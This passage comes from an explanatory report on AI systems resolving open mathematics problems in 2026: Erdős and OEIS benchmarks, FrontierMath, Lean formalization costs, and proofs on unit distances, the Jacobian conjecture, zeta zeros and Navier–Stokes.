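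On Tao's advice, Feng and colleagues emphasized the failures. They note that people who say AI is accelerating science tend to cite tasks it did faster than a person and leave out the hours spent checking its errors. In this run, mathematicians had to reject more than ten flawed solutions for every one that answered the intended question.

### AlphaProof Nexus on formal statements

Requiring a Lean proof removes most of that checking. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tried this on 353 statements of open Erdős problems, and their best system resolved nine, or 2.5 percent. The system is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. The 353 were all the Erdős statements that volunteers and staff had written in Lean by then for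 Formal Conjectures, an open-source library.

The library splits some problems into parts and includes variants, so several statements can come from one problem. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements came from seven problems and that the system had unambiguously resolved four of those problems. Bloom's site also counts a fifth, problem 741, as solved, although one reading of the word "density" in it remains open. The system settled two of the three parts of problem 12 and only a variant of problem 138.

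Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalog of number patterns, and proved 44, or 9 percent. The higher rate partly reflects how they chose the problems. According to *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski 2026), they began with 2,649 conjectures and asked Gemini to select 500 that were interesting but not famous and seemed suited to automated proof. They then dropped eight for technical reasons.

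The reported cost was a few hundred dollars per problem. If that applies to every problem attempted, and the average was $300, the Erdős run cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine statements resolved.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath: Open Problems as a pilot in January 2026. Each problem asks for an object that is hard to find, but a program can grade the answer. One asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their places. A computer can compare every pair of rows almost instantly, but there are far too many possible grids to search them all.

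AI solved its first problem from the collection in March. Will Brian and Paul Larson had published the problem, about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points), in 2019 and failed to solve it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Barreto and Price got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI then found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could also sometimes solve it in Epoch AI's own harness. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved nothing in the collection when Epoch AI first tested it, so failure in a few runs does not show that a model cannot solve a problem.

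The collection grew to 50 problems on July 31, 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI had solved three. In August, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which a team of three people and Claude had found. Credit is often hard to assign. Another problem concerned a symmetry group called M₂₃, and one author of a solution said that separating the human and AI reasoning would be practically impossible. Epoch AI at first attributed that solution to people. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was essential but did not work alone, and relabeled several problems. If these joint solutions count as AI's, as Epoch AI suggests for simple comparisons, AI had solved at least four of the 50.

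Even this modest tally depends on which problems stay in the collection. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* records that Brian's problem was among those removed in July, because in hindsight it was not notable enough. Another problem with an AI solution had been removed in March because no solution to it would be publishable. These judgments may be sound, but removing problems after AI has solved them lowers the tally.

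Some of the problems also ask for an object that does not exist. A program can only check the properties of a proposed object, so it cannot confirm that none exists. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath: Open Problems* estimates that 10 to 40 percent of the problems are impossible for this reason. Three solutions out of 50 would then be 7 to 10 percent of the solvable problems. The tally also includes solutions by outsiders, who can try as often as they like, so it is not the success rate of any one model.

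### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős measures individual models, on harder problems than the earlier Erdős runs. In August 2026, Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then open on his site. He looked for the most interesting and difficult ones and included a problem only if a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. According to Epoch AI, he estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber. Bloom calls the selection personal, and it favors his interests. For instance, seven problems are about Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum.

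Each model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can use mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. A separate program checks that the model has proved exactly the statement it received, without redefining a term or assuming the result.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126, which is 3 percent of the set. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

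Epoch AI also gave Astra many further attempts, often with larger budgets. These don't count toward the score, but they raised its total to five:

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets with distinct subset sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Coloring graphs that are nearly two-colorable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
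| 126 | Primes that divide the sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, so its success on them was not luck. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think its six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments and its four proofs of problem 126 also contain three.

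### Problem 1: distinct subset sums

There are 16 ways to choose some, all or none of the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8, and each choice has a different total, from 0 to 15. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also give 16 different totals, and the largest number in that set is 7 instead of 8. Erdős asked how small the largest number in a set of a given size can be if every choice must have a different total.

The first n powers of two end at 2ⁿ⁻¹, half of 2ⁿ. In 1998 Tom Bohman lowered this to about 22 percent for large sets. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The problem dates from 1931, when he was 18, and he later called it "perhaps my first serious problem."

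A counting argument gives a weaker bound. If the largest number is N, all 2ⁿ totals lie between 0 and n × N. The totals are all different, so n × N + 1 must be at least 2ⁿ, and N cannot be much smaller than 2ⁿ/n. Erdős and Moser later improved this bound to a constant multiple of 2ⁿ/√n. As a share of 2ⁿ, that still shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the conjecture remained open.

Astra disproved the conjecture. For any fraction, even a millionth, there is a set with distinct totals whose largest number is less than that fraction of 2ⁿ. The proof constructs larger and larger square arrays of fractions whose determinants shrink toward zero, then turns them into sets of whole numbers. It does not show how many numbers a set needs for its largest to be below a millionth of 2ⁿ, though Bloom thinks a little more work could probably establish this.

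### The cost of a solution

Astra's official run cost up to $300 for each of the 68 conjectures, or $20,400 in total. It produced two solutions, so each cost up to $10,200 when the failed attempts are counted. The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247. Reporting only those figures would understate the cost per solution by a factor of up to about 44.

The Astra run cost more than this. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered the run at the prices of a cheaper model. The failed attempts stopped at a nominal $300 but cost between $545 and $572 each. Astra also disproved problem 1 in the same run for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count this solution because it was over the limit. Including the extra spending and the extra solution, the total was about $37,000 for three solutions, or roughly $12,000 each.

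Repeated attempts solved more problems, but at a much higher cost per problem. Astra's attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or at least $44,000 for each of the five problems it solved. After the first three, the rest of the spending led to only two more solutions, to problems 548 and 571, at more than $90,000 each.

Nearly all of this was spent on failures. Astra completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures and solved none. If all those attempts had the same chance of success, that chance was probably below 2 percent. But a single attempt is a poor test for problems like 548 and 571. If a model succeeds one time in three, it has about a 70 percent chance of at least one success in three attempts. More attempts are therefore worth paying for on some problems and nearly useless on others, and nobody knows in advance which problems would benefit.

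Adamczewski and Bloom consider $10,000 a modest price for settling an important open problem. That figure doesn't include the time experts need to understand the proof. Bloom has posted informal explanations of all five solutions, but he finds the proof of problem 571 the most difficult and thinks people will need some time to understand it properly.

The scores soon stopped reflecting the best AI could do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks solutions from any source, listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by October 29, 2026. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month.

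### How Lean affects the scores

A test that requires Lean can underestimate a model's mathematical ability, because the model has to both find a proof and formalize it within the same budget. A mathematician writing an ordinary paper can cite a known theorem in one line, but a model working in Lean must first prove any theorem it needs that is not in the standard library.

Proving background theorems that Lean's library lacks can take far more work than the new argument. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Erdős problem 90, which is about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The written proof was 18 pages long. A later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem missing from the library. A model that had the same idea during FrontierMath Erdős would very probably have run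 out of money and scored zero.

The solutions Astra did find are consistent with this. Its arguments for problems 74 and 126 are elementary, and its proof of 548 is a short count of orderings of a graph's points. Such proofs are relatively easy to write in Lean. The solutions may be of this kind because the format filtered out ideas that depend on more theory, or because Astra is better at elementary arguments. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

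The format also gives no credit for some valuable results. If a model proved that an Erdős conjecture implies a famous unsolved problem, mathematicians might conclude that nothing more could be done on the conjecture for now, but the model would score nothing.

Yet Lean also helps the models by immediately showing when a step fails. Aletheia had no such check in December, and when experts graded solutions that its verifier had approved, they found that two-thirds were flawed. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that even a basic program that alternated between writing Lean and checking it could reproduce all of their best system's successes on Erdős problems, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones.

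### Comparing the rates

The studies give these rates, along with one for OpenAI's October release:

| Attempts | Problems tried | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, December 2025 | 700 Erdős problems | 4 new, 2 of them partial | 0.6% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, May 2026 | 353 Erdős statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, May 2026 | 492 OEIS conjectures | 44 | 9% |
| Any AI on FrontierMath: Open Problems, to July 2026 | 50 problems | 3 | 6% |
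| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős, official run | 68 conjectures | 2 | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts | 68 conjectures | 5 | 7% |
| Anyone on FrontierMath Erdős, to October 29, 2026 | 68 conjectures | 17 | 25% |
| OpenAI's internal model, October 2026 | about 4,000 problems | 372 families of results | about 9% |

The last row is the least certain. Liu notes that about half of OpenAI's manuscripts were unverified at release, and a family of related results is not directly comparable to a solved problem.

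Ranking the systems by the last column would be a mistake. AlphaProof Nexus did better on the OEIS conjectures than Astra did on Bloom's 68 problems, but Gemini had picked the OEIS conjectures partly because they looked provable, while Bloom had picked his problems partly because they looked difficult. Some rows cover one attempt at a fixed price, and others cover any number of attempts by anyone. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Tao co-wrote, argues that benchmark scores and solutions to open problems are different kinds of achievement rather than points on one scale. It recommends reporting the exact problem, the tools, the computing and any human help with each result.

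The list of open Erdős problems also changed between the runs. By August 2026, people had been running AI on the site's problems for months and had solved many of the easier ones. A model that solved the same share of the remaining problems as Aletheia did of the original 700 would probably be better at mathematics than Aletheia.

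## When did AI first settle problems that specialists had worked on for decades?

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, a geometry problem he posed in 1946. Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton, believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Far fewer specialists had worked on problem 1196, which AI solved in April. By mid-August, AI had also disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, greatly improved a bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and solved or advanced ten more old problems.

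### The unit distance problem

The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A 5 by 5 grid with spacing 1 has 40 such pairs, because each of its five rows and five columns contains four. Reducing the spacing to 1/√5 raises the count to 48, because the points exactly 1 apart are then those separated by a knight's move in chess (1² + 2² = 5).

In a larger grid, a point can have more others at distance 1. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* gives the example of spacing 1/5. Because 25 is both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4², a point well inside the grid then has 12 others at distance 1. With spacing 1/√65, it has 16. But those 16 are more grid steps away, so more of them fall outside the grid when the point is near an edge. On a 16 by 16 grid, spacing 1/5 gives 976 pairs at distance 1 and spacing 1/√65 gives 912.

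Erdős obtained about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a fixed number, by choosing a good spacing for each size of grid. The exponent falls toward 1 as n grows, because log log n increases without limit, though extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better and that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. He could prove only that the number of pairs is at most a constant times n^(3/2). In 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered that exponent to 4/3, and nobody has lowered it since.

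Erdős eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. In April 2026, Bloom put the problem on his list of the top ten Erdős problems, partly because the easy AI solutions over the winter had led some people to think all Erdős problems were trivial. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not within a month.

OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that the company was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. The proof shows that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, who had done the literature searches of the previous autumn, checked the result. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) then gave a shorter proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, with their individual views of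 what the model had done. They write that the model generated the mathematics in one attempt, and that people later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the exposition.

With the largest computing budget, the model solved the problem again in about half of OpenAI's reruns, according to Understanding AI. Liu adds that Anthropic reported a slightly weaker disproof by Claude Mythos a few days later and said it was independent.

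### How number fields give more unit distances

The construction extends Erdős's grid. Each grid point (a, b), with a and b whole, can be treated as the complex number a + bi. These numbers are called Gaussian integers, and they factor into primes much as whole numbers do. Some ordinary primes split into two Gaussian factors, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives a point at distance √65 from zero. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Each additional prime that splits doubles the number of choices. But Erdős's gain was small because the available primes get larger (5, 13, 17, 29 and so on), so the circle through these points grows and requires a bigger grid.

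A number field is a system of numbers made by adding roots of polynomials to the ordinary fractions. Its degree is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers, so a field whose numbers look like a + bi has degree 2. Each field has its own version of the integers. In a field of high degree, a single ordinary prime can split into many factors, and this lets the number of choices grow without using larger primes. The proof then works roughly as follows:

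1. Choose a field of degree 2f in which a fixed ordinary prime splits into f pairs of factors. Alon and colleagues use the prime 101.
2. Make a choice from each pair, as with 2 + i and 2 − i, and multiply the results. The number of combinations grows exponentially with f. Dividing one of these products by its complex conjugate gives a number with absolute value 1, just as (2 + i)/(2 − i) is (3 + 4i)/5.
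3. Picture the field's integers, divided by a suitable whole number, as a grid in a space with f complex coordinates. The proof uses a type of field in which a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them.
4. Take all the grid points in a bounded region and keep only one coordinate of each, which places them in the plane. Adding a number from step 2 moves a point by exactly 1 in the plane. It also moves the point by only 1 in every other coordinate, so the new point is still in the region unless the old one was near the edge.

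A typical point therefore has as many partners at distance 1 as there are numbers from step 2. If the region contains n = 1,024^f points and step 2 gives 2^f numbers, a typical point has about n^0.1 partners, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The total number of pairs at distance 1 is then about n^1.1, however large f becomes. Erdős thought the exponent could not stay a fixed amount above 1.

This could fail because some combinations of prime factors do not correspond to actual numbers in the field, or because the grid may be too sparse. Both losses stay manageable if a quantity called the discriminant grows at most exponentially with f. Golod and Shafarevich had long ago shown how to construct infinite sequences of such fields, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown how to make chosen primes split in them. Taking higher powers of the prime factors in step 2 gives enough combinations to outweigh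 the losses.

The short version of the proof gives an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Within days, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) raised it to 1.014 by sharpening every step. Even so, the advantage appears only for enormous numbers of points. A small pattern built in a similar way, shown in Understanding AI, has 5,916 unit distances among 1,345 points, while a square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632. The true maximum is still unknown and could grow at any rate between n^1.014 and n^(4/3).

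### Why specialists had missed it

Most people had tried to prove the conjecture because, like Erdős, they thought it was true. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little but never considered trying to disprove it. The number theorist Arul Shankar read the model's log and noticed that it spent most of its reasoning looking for a counterexample.

Will Sawin also gives a mathematical reason. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick one number field and take larger and larger regions of it. Every choice of field gives essentially Erdős's old bound, so nothing suggests that a sequence of fields would do better. The AI proof instead kept the size of the region fixed and increased the field's degree. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He thought of increasing the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic"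 that takes a lot of time and often fails.

Bloom concludes that a person would have needed an unlikely combination of enough time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove the conjecture, a belief that other number fields could help, and a good knowledge of class field theory, the part of number theory that supplies those fields. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the experts who explained the proof would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together a month earlier and asked for one, but nobody had a reason to do that.

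### How new the proof was

The main tools were all already in the literature. Alon and colleagues trace the counting argument in step 2 to an idea that Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used for a different purpose, and note that mathematicians had used fields of growing degree to build codes and sphere packings. They describe the growing degree as a novel ingredient in this setting. Shankar went further and credited the model with "original ingenious ideas." Bloom thought mathematicians learned something about geometry from the result, because it showed how much number theory bears on such questions. But he noted that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

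Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For unit distances, the first hint would be "look for a counterexample", and a later one would be to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. He guesses that a few hints would be enough. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010s solution of a related Erdős problem, on distinct distances, would need many more, because it used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the question. Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, found that the public GPT-5.5 could also disprove the unit distance conjecture after a small hint, which supports Gowers's estimate for that problem.

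The result combined known methods in a new way, but Gowers would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. Daniel Litt, who had helped check it, called it the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself.

Wood objected that the AI paper did not cite closely related earlier work. Colleagues assume that human authors who do this did not know about the work, but a model has in some sense read all of it. Victor Wang wondered whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had expected an AI company to use their papers for a headline result.

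### The sum-product conjecture

On May 28, eight days after the announcement, Schildkraut (2026) gave a talk at Stanford on a disproof of another Erdős conjecture. The unit distance construction had inspired the disproof. The conjecture concerns the sums and products of pairs of numbers from a finite set, where a number may be paired with itself. Evenly spaced numbers, such as {1, 2, 3, 4}, have few sums. This set gives 7 different sums and 9 different products. Numbers that grow by a fixed factor, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, have few products. This set gives 10 sums and 7 products. Erdős conjectured that no large set can have few of both. For a set of n numbers, at least one of the two counts should be about n², or more exactly n^(2−o(1)).

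Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, constructed arbitrarily large sets of n numbers whose pairs give at most n^(2−c) distinct sums and at most n^(2−c) distinct products. They estimate that c can be at least 0.00000087. They built each set by multiplying every member of one set by every member of another. The first contains integers of a number field that lie in a small box, so their sums often coincide. The second contains units of the field, whose products often coincide. A unit is an integer of the field whose reciprocal is also an integer of the field, such as 1 + √2, whose reciprocal is √2 − 1.

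Mathematicians had tried a similar construction with ordinary whole numbers, multiplying an interval by powers of a fixed number. But the powers spread out so quickly that the saving was only logarithmic. Fields of high degree have many more units of moderate size, which makes the saving large enough to disprove the conjecture.

People did almost all of this work. Bloom and colleagues used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board in the early stages, and it suggested a short proof of one lemma. The episode is therefore better evidence of how useful the unit distance idea was than of what AI could do alone. Quanta Magazine calls the unit distance disproof the first historically significant proof by an AI model, partly because of this influence.

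The conjecture may still be true for whole numbers, which were Erdős's main interest. *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (Lemley and Chew, 2026) shows that the new construction cannot give counterexamples within any fixed number field, so the degree of the fields has to keep growing.

### The Jacobian conjecture

In July, AI settled a famous problem with a few lines of algebra. A polynomial map computes each coordinate of a new point with a polynomial in the old coordinates. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) is a polynomial map, and so is its inverse, which sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²). The Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks small regions near each point, and in this example it is 1 everywhere. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map has an inverse near that point.

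In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map must have a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. This is true for one variable because a polynomial with constant nonzero slope is a straight line. The Jacobian conjecture is that it is true for any number of variables. The mathematician Stephen Smale included the conjecture in his 1998 list of 18 problems for the next century, according to a press report quoted by Human Progress.

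On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample on X that he had found with Claude Fable 5. It sends the point (x, y, z) to a point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Checking the counterexample requires no theory. Routine algebra shows that the determinant is −2 for every x, y and z. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) lists three points that the map sends to (−1/4, 0, 0): (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). For example, the last coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Because the map sends all three points to the same place, it has no inverse. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the result within a day in Isabelle, a proof-checking program similar to Lean (*Formal Verification of an Explicit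 Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

Finding the map was the hard part. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that it is easy to write down polynomial maps that have a constant determinant, or ones that merge points, but very hard to find one that does both.

Within four days, people had worked out why the example works. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits the geometric explanation to David Speyer. A point on a plane curve and a position along the tangent line at that point together determine a point in the plane, which gives a map. Several tangents pass through a typical point, as two do through any point outside a parabola, so the map sends different inputs to the same point. With the right choice of curve, the map's Jacobian determinant is zero only on the curve, where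 tangents come together.

Alpöge's map adds a third variable and changes the coordinates so that the factor causing the zeros cancels and the determinant is constant. Points that would have come together on the curve go to infinity instead. The curve is a cubic with three tangents through a typical point, so the map usually sends three points to one.

Gao calls this mechanism "strikingly classical." Generations of algebraists had failed to find such a formula, but the new one relied on geometry that mathematicians had long understood.

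The cancellation needs the third variable, so the example does not settle the conjecture in two dimensions. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged extends the example to every higher dimension, but nobody knows how to reduce it to two. A two-dimensional counterexample would also need a polynomial of degree above 100, because Moh verified the conjecture in two dimensions up to that degree. The highest degree in Alpöge's map is 7.

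*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) shows the same obstacle in a different way. No coordinate of an invertible map can be a product of simpler polynomials, so a map with constant determinant is a counterexample if one of its coordinates is such a product. The polynomial x + x²y, which equals x(1 + xy), is a promising start in three dimensions, but its degree is too low to work in two dimensions. Liu notes that experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case.

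### Zeros of the zeta function

The Riemann zeta function, a function of complex numbers, encodes the distribution of the primes. The Riemann hypothesis, which AI proved in November, is that all its zeros lie on a certain vertical line in the complex plane, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Until August 2026, mathematicians could prove this for only 41.6 percent of the zeros. An unreleased research version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2 percent. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* specifies that the new bound is for simple zeros, where the function's slope is not also zero.

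Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how this happened. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself:

| Job | Copies |
|---|---|
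| Developing the key mathematical ideas | 2 |
| Contributing ideas to those two | 13 |
| Looking for new ideas without success | 30 |
| Checking the arguments | 13 |
| Helping to write the first paper | 2 |

The copies ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. They also downloaded 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found the result, and proved it again from scratch. Sumner contributed little beyond messages such as "keep going," which seem to have mattered because Claude at first doubted it could make progress. Two Anthropic mathematicians then studied the proof, and Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston examined the paper as outside experts. Claude and another employee also wrote a Lean version.

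The proof relies heavily on earlier work. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying how the zeros are spaced, but they required assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh had recently removed that assumption. Claude combined their results with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri and added an inequality.

Such an inequality can show, for example, that if a list of numbers adds up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, at least five of the numbers must be positive. In Claude's proof, roughly, zeros on the line contribute positive numbers to the list and zeros off the line contribute negative ones. Facts about the primes supply the two totals, which imply that at least a certain share of the zeros must lie on the line. According to Anthropic's account, treating both kinds of zero together was the step that made the earlier results sufficient.

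James Maynard of the University of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea," which the result seems to provide (*No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*). A new idea is stronger evidence of originality than a formula that fits a classical pattern, although Claude's idea was a short step from a large body of human work. The article also quotes Andrew Sutherland, who thought the result showed that AI could do research, not only solve the problems people gave it. Claude had failed at the problem it was given and found a related one where it could make progress.

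Maynard saw no way to extend the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. Even a bound of 100 percent would not prove the hypothesis, because infinitely many exceptions can still make up 0 percent of the total, as square numbers do among whole numbers.

### OpenAI's ten August results

On August 1, OpenAI released results on ten problems by an internal version of Astra. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the collection ran to 249 pages and included complete Lean proofs for all ten. One of the results is the construction of a non-sofic group. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and reversed, such as the rotations of a cube, and it is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can imitate it as closely as one likes. Whether every group is sofic had been an open question since Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999. Astra also disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, about when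 an algebra built from a group determines the group, and found new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, by OpenAI, reports that finding all the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) points out that the company did not say how many other problems it had tried without success.

Henry Yuen, who had worked on one of the ten problems for a couple of years in graduate school, was moved more by these results than by the earlier ones. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen 2026), he writes that he felt the importance of several of the questions "in my bones."

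The results may owe more to recent human work than OpenAI first suggested. The company said there had been no progress on the main result of each problem for at least a decade. But experts who read the proofs told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Liu reports that researchers also raised the possibility that key ideas came from their unpublished work. Outsiders can compare the proofs with published papers, but they can't check whether a model had access to unpublished work.

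## What did the results of autumn 2026 add, from Navier–Stokes to the Riemann hypothesis?

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, chose seven unsolved problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each. By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had solved one of these Millennium Prize Problems, the Poincaré conjecture. In September OpenAI announced an AI proof that settles a second, about fluids. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved a third, the Riemann hypothesis. Between those two results, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on other open problems. Some of these results came with complete formal proofs, while others had hardly been checked.

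### How a fluid equation can break down

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to a fluid such as water or air:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

Here u is the velocity at each point and time. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as the flow carries it along. The right side adds up friction, differences in the pressure p, and any outside force f, such as gravity. The number ν is the fluid's viscosity. A second equation rules out compression.

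Blow-up means that an initially smooth flow becomes infinitely fast at some point after a finite time. Real fluids consist of molecules and cannot do this, so blow-up would be a flaw in the equations. The term (u·∇)u lets a flow strengthen itself, while friction evens it out. The much simpler equation dy/dt = y² − y behaves similarly: y shrinks toward zero if it starts at 1/2, but becomes infinite at about t = 0.69 if it starts at 2. Fluids that start slowly enough also stay smooth forever, as Fefferman (2022) notes in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, the Clay Institute's official description of the problem, but nobody knew whether faster flows do.

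Blow-up is easy to arrange with a suitable outside force. If we add a force f to the simple equation, we can choose any y, such as 1/(1 − t), which is infinite at t = 1, and find a force that produces it. Here that force is also 1/(1 − t), and an infinite force having an infinite effect is unsurprising. The challenge is to find a flow that becomes infinitely fast under a smooth force, one that stays finite along with all its rates of change.

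### OpenAI's result and the official wording

Fefferman's description requires a proof of any one of four statements:

| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| B | Repeating, like wallpaper | None | The same |
| C | Unbounded | Smooth | For some smooth starting flow and force, no solution stays smooth |
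| D | Repeating | Smooth | The same |

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal system had proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches along its axis, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* As its core shrinks, the acceleration, pressure and friction terms grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the force left over is smooth.

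OpenAI says that this proves C and D. Liu points out that it is not the unforced problem, and A and B remain undecided. But the official wording explicitly allows a smooth force, so a proof of C or D is enough. Liu also mentions a dispute over whether OpenAI's formal statement faithfully captures the informal one, which Lean cannot resolve.

The strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026) explains it in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, shortening the equation to N(u) = f, where f is the force. The strategy starts with a smooth flow u and adds a correction v that varies over much shorter distances. This requires an extra force of N(u + v) − N(u). If v is fairly large but the extra force is tiny, the step can be repeated with finer and finer corrections. In the limit,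 the flow blows up while the force stays smooth.

Keeping the force smooth was hard because a fine ripple can be tiny and still bend sharply. For example, sin(1000x)/1000 never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 1 and the rate of change of its slope reaches 1,000. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used their method to make a version of the frictionless Euler equations blow up, but only with a force that wasn't smooth, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

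OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, copies of the model that worked in parallel and sent one another messages. The agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean. Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars. The manuscript is 166 pages long, and the Lean version has about 230,000 lines. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) thought the proof was correct but very hard to learn from. Martin Hairer, who won a Fields Medal for work on random equations, told NPR that everyone had expected this to be the next Millennium problem solved.

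### The dispute over credit

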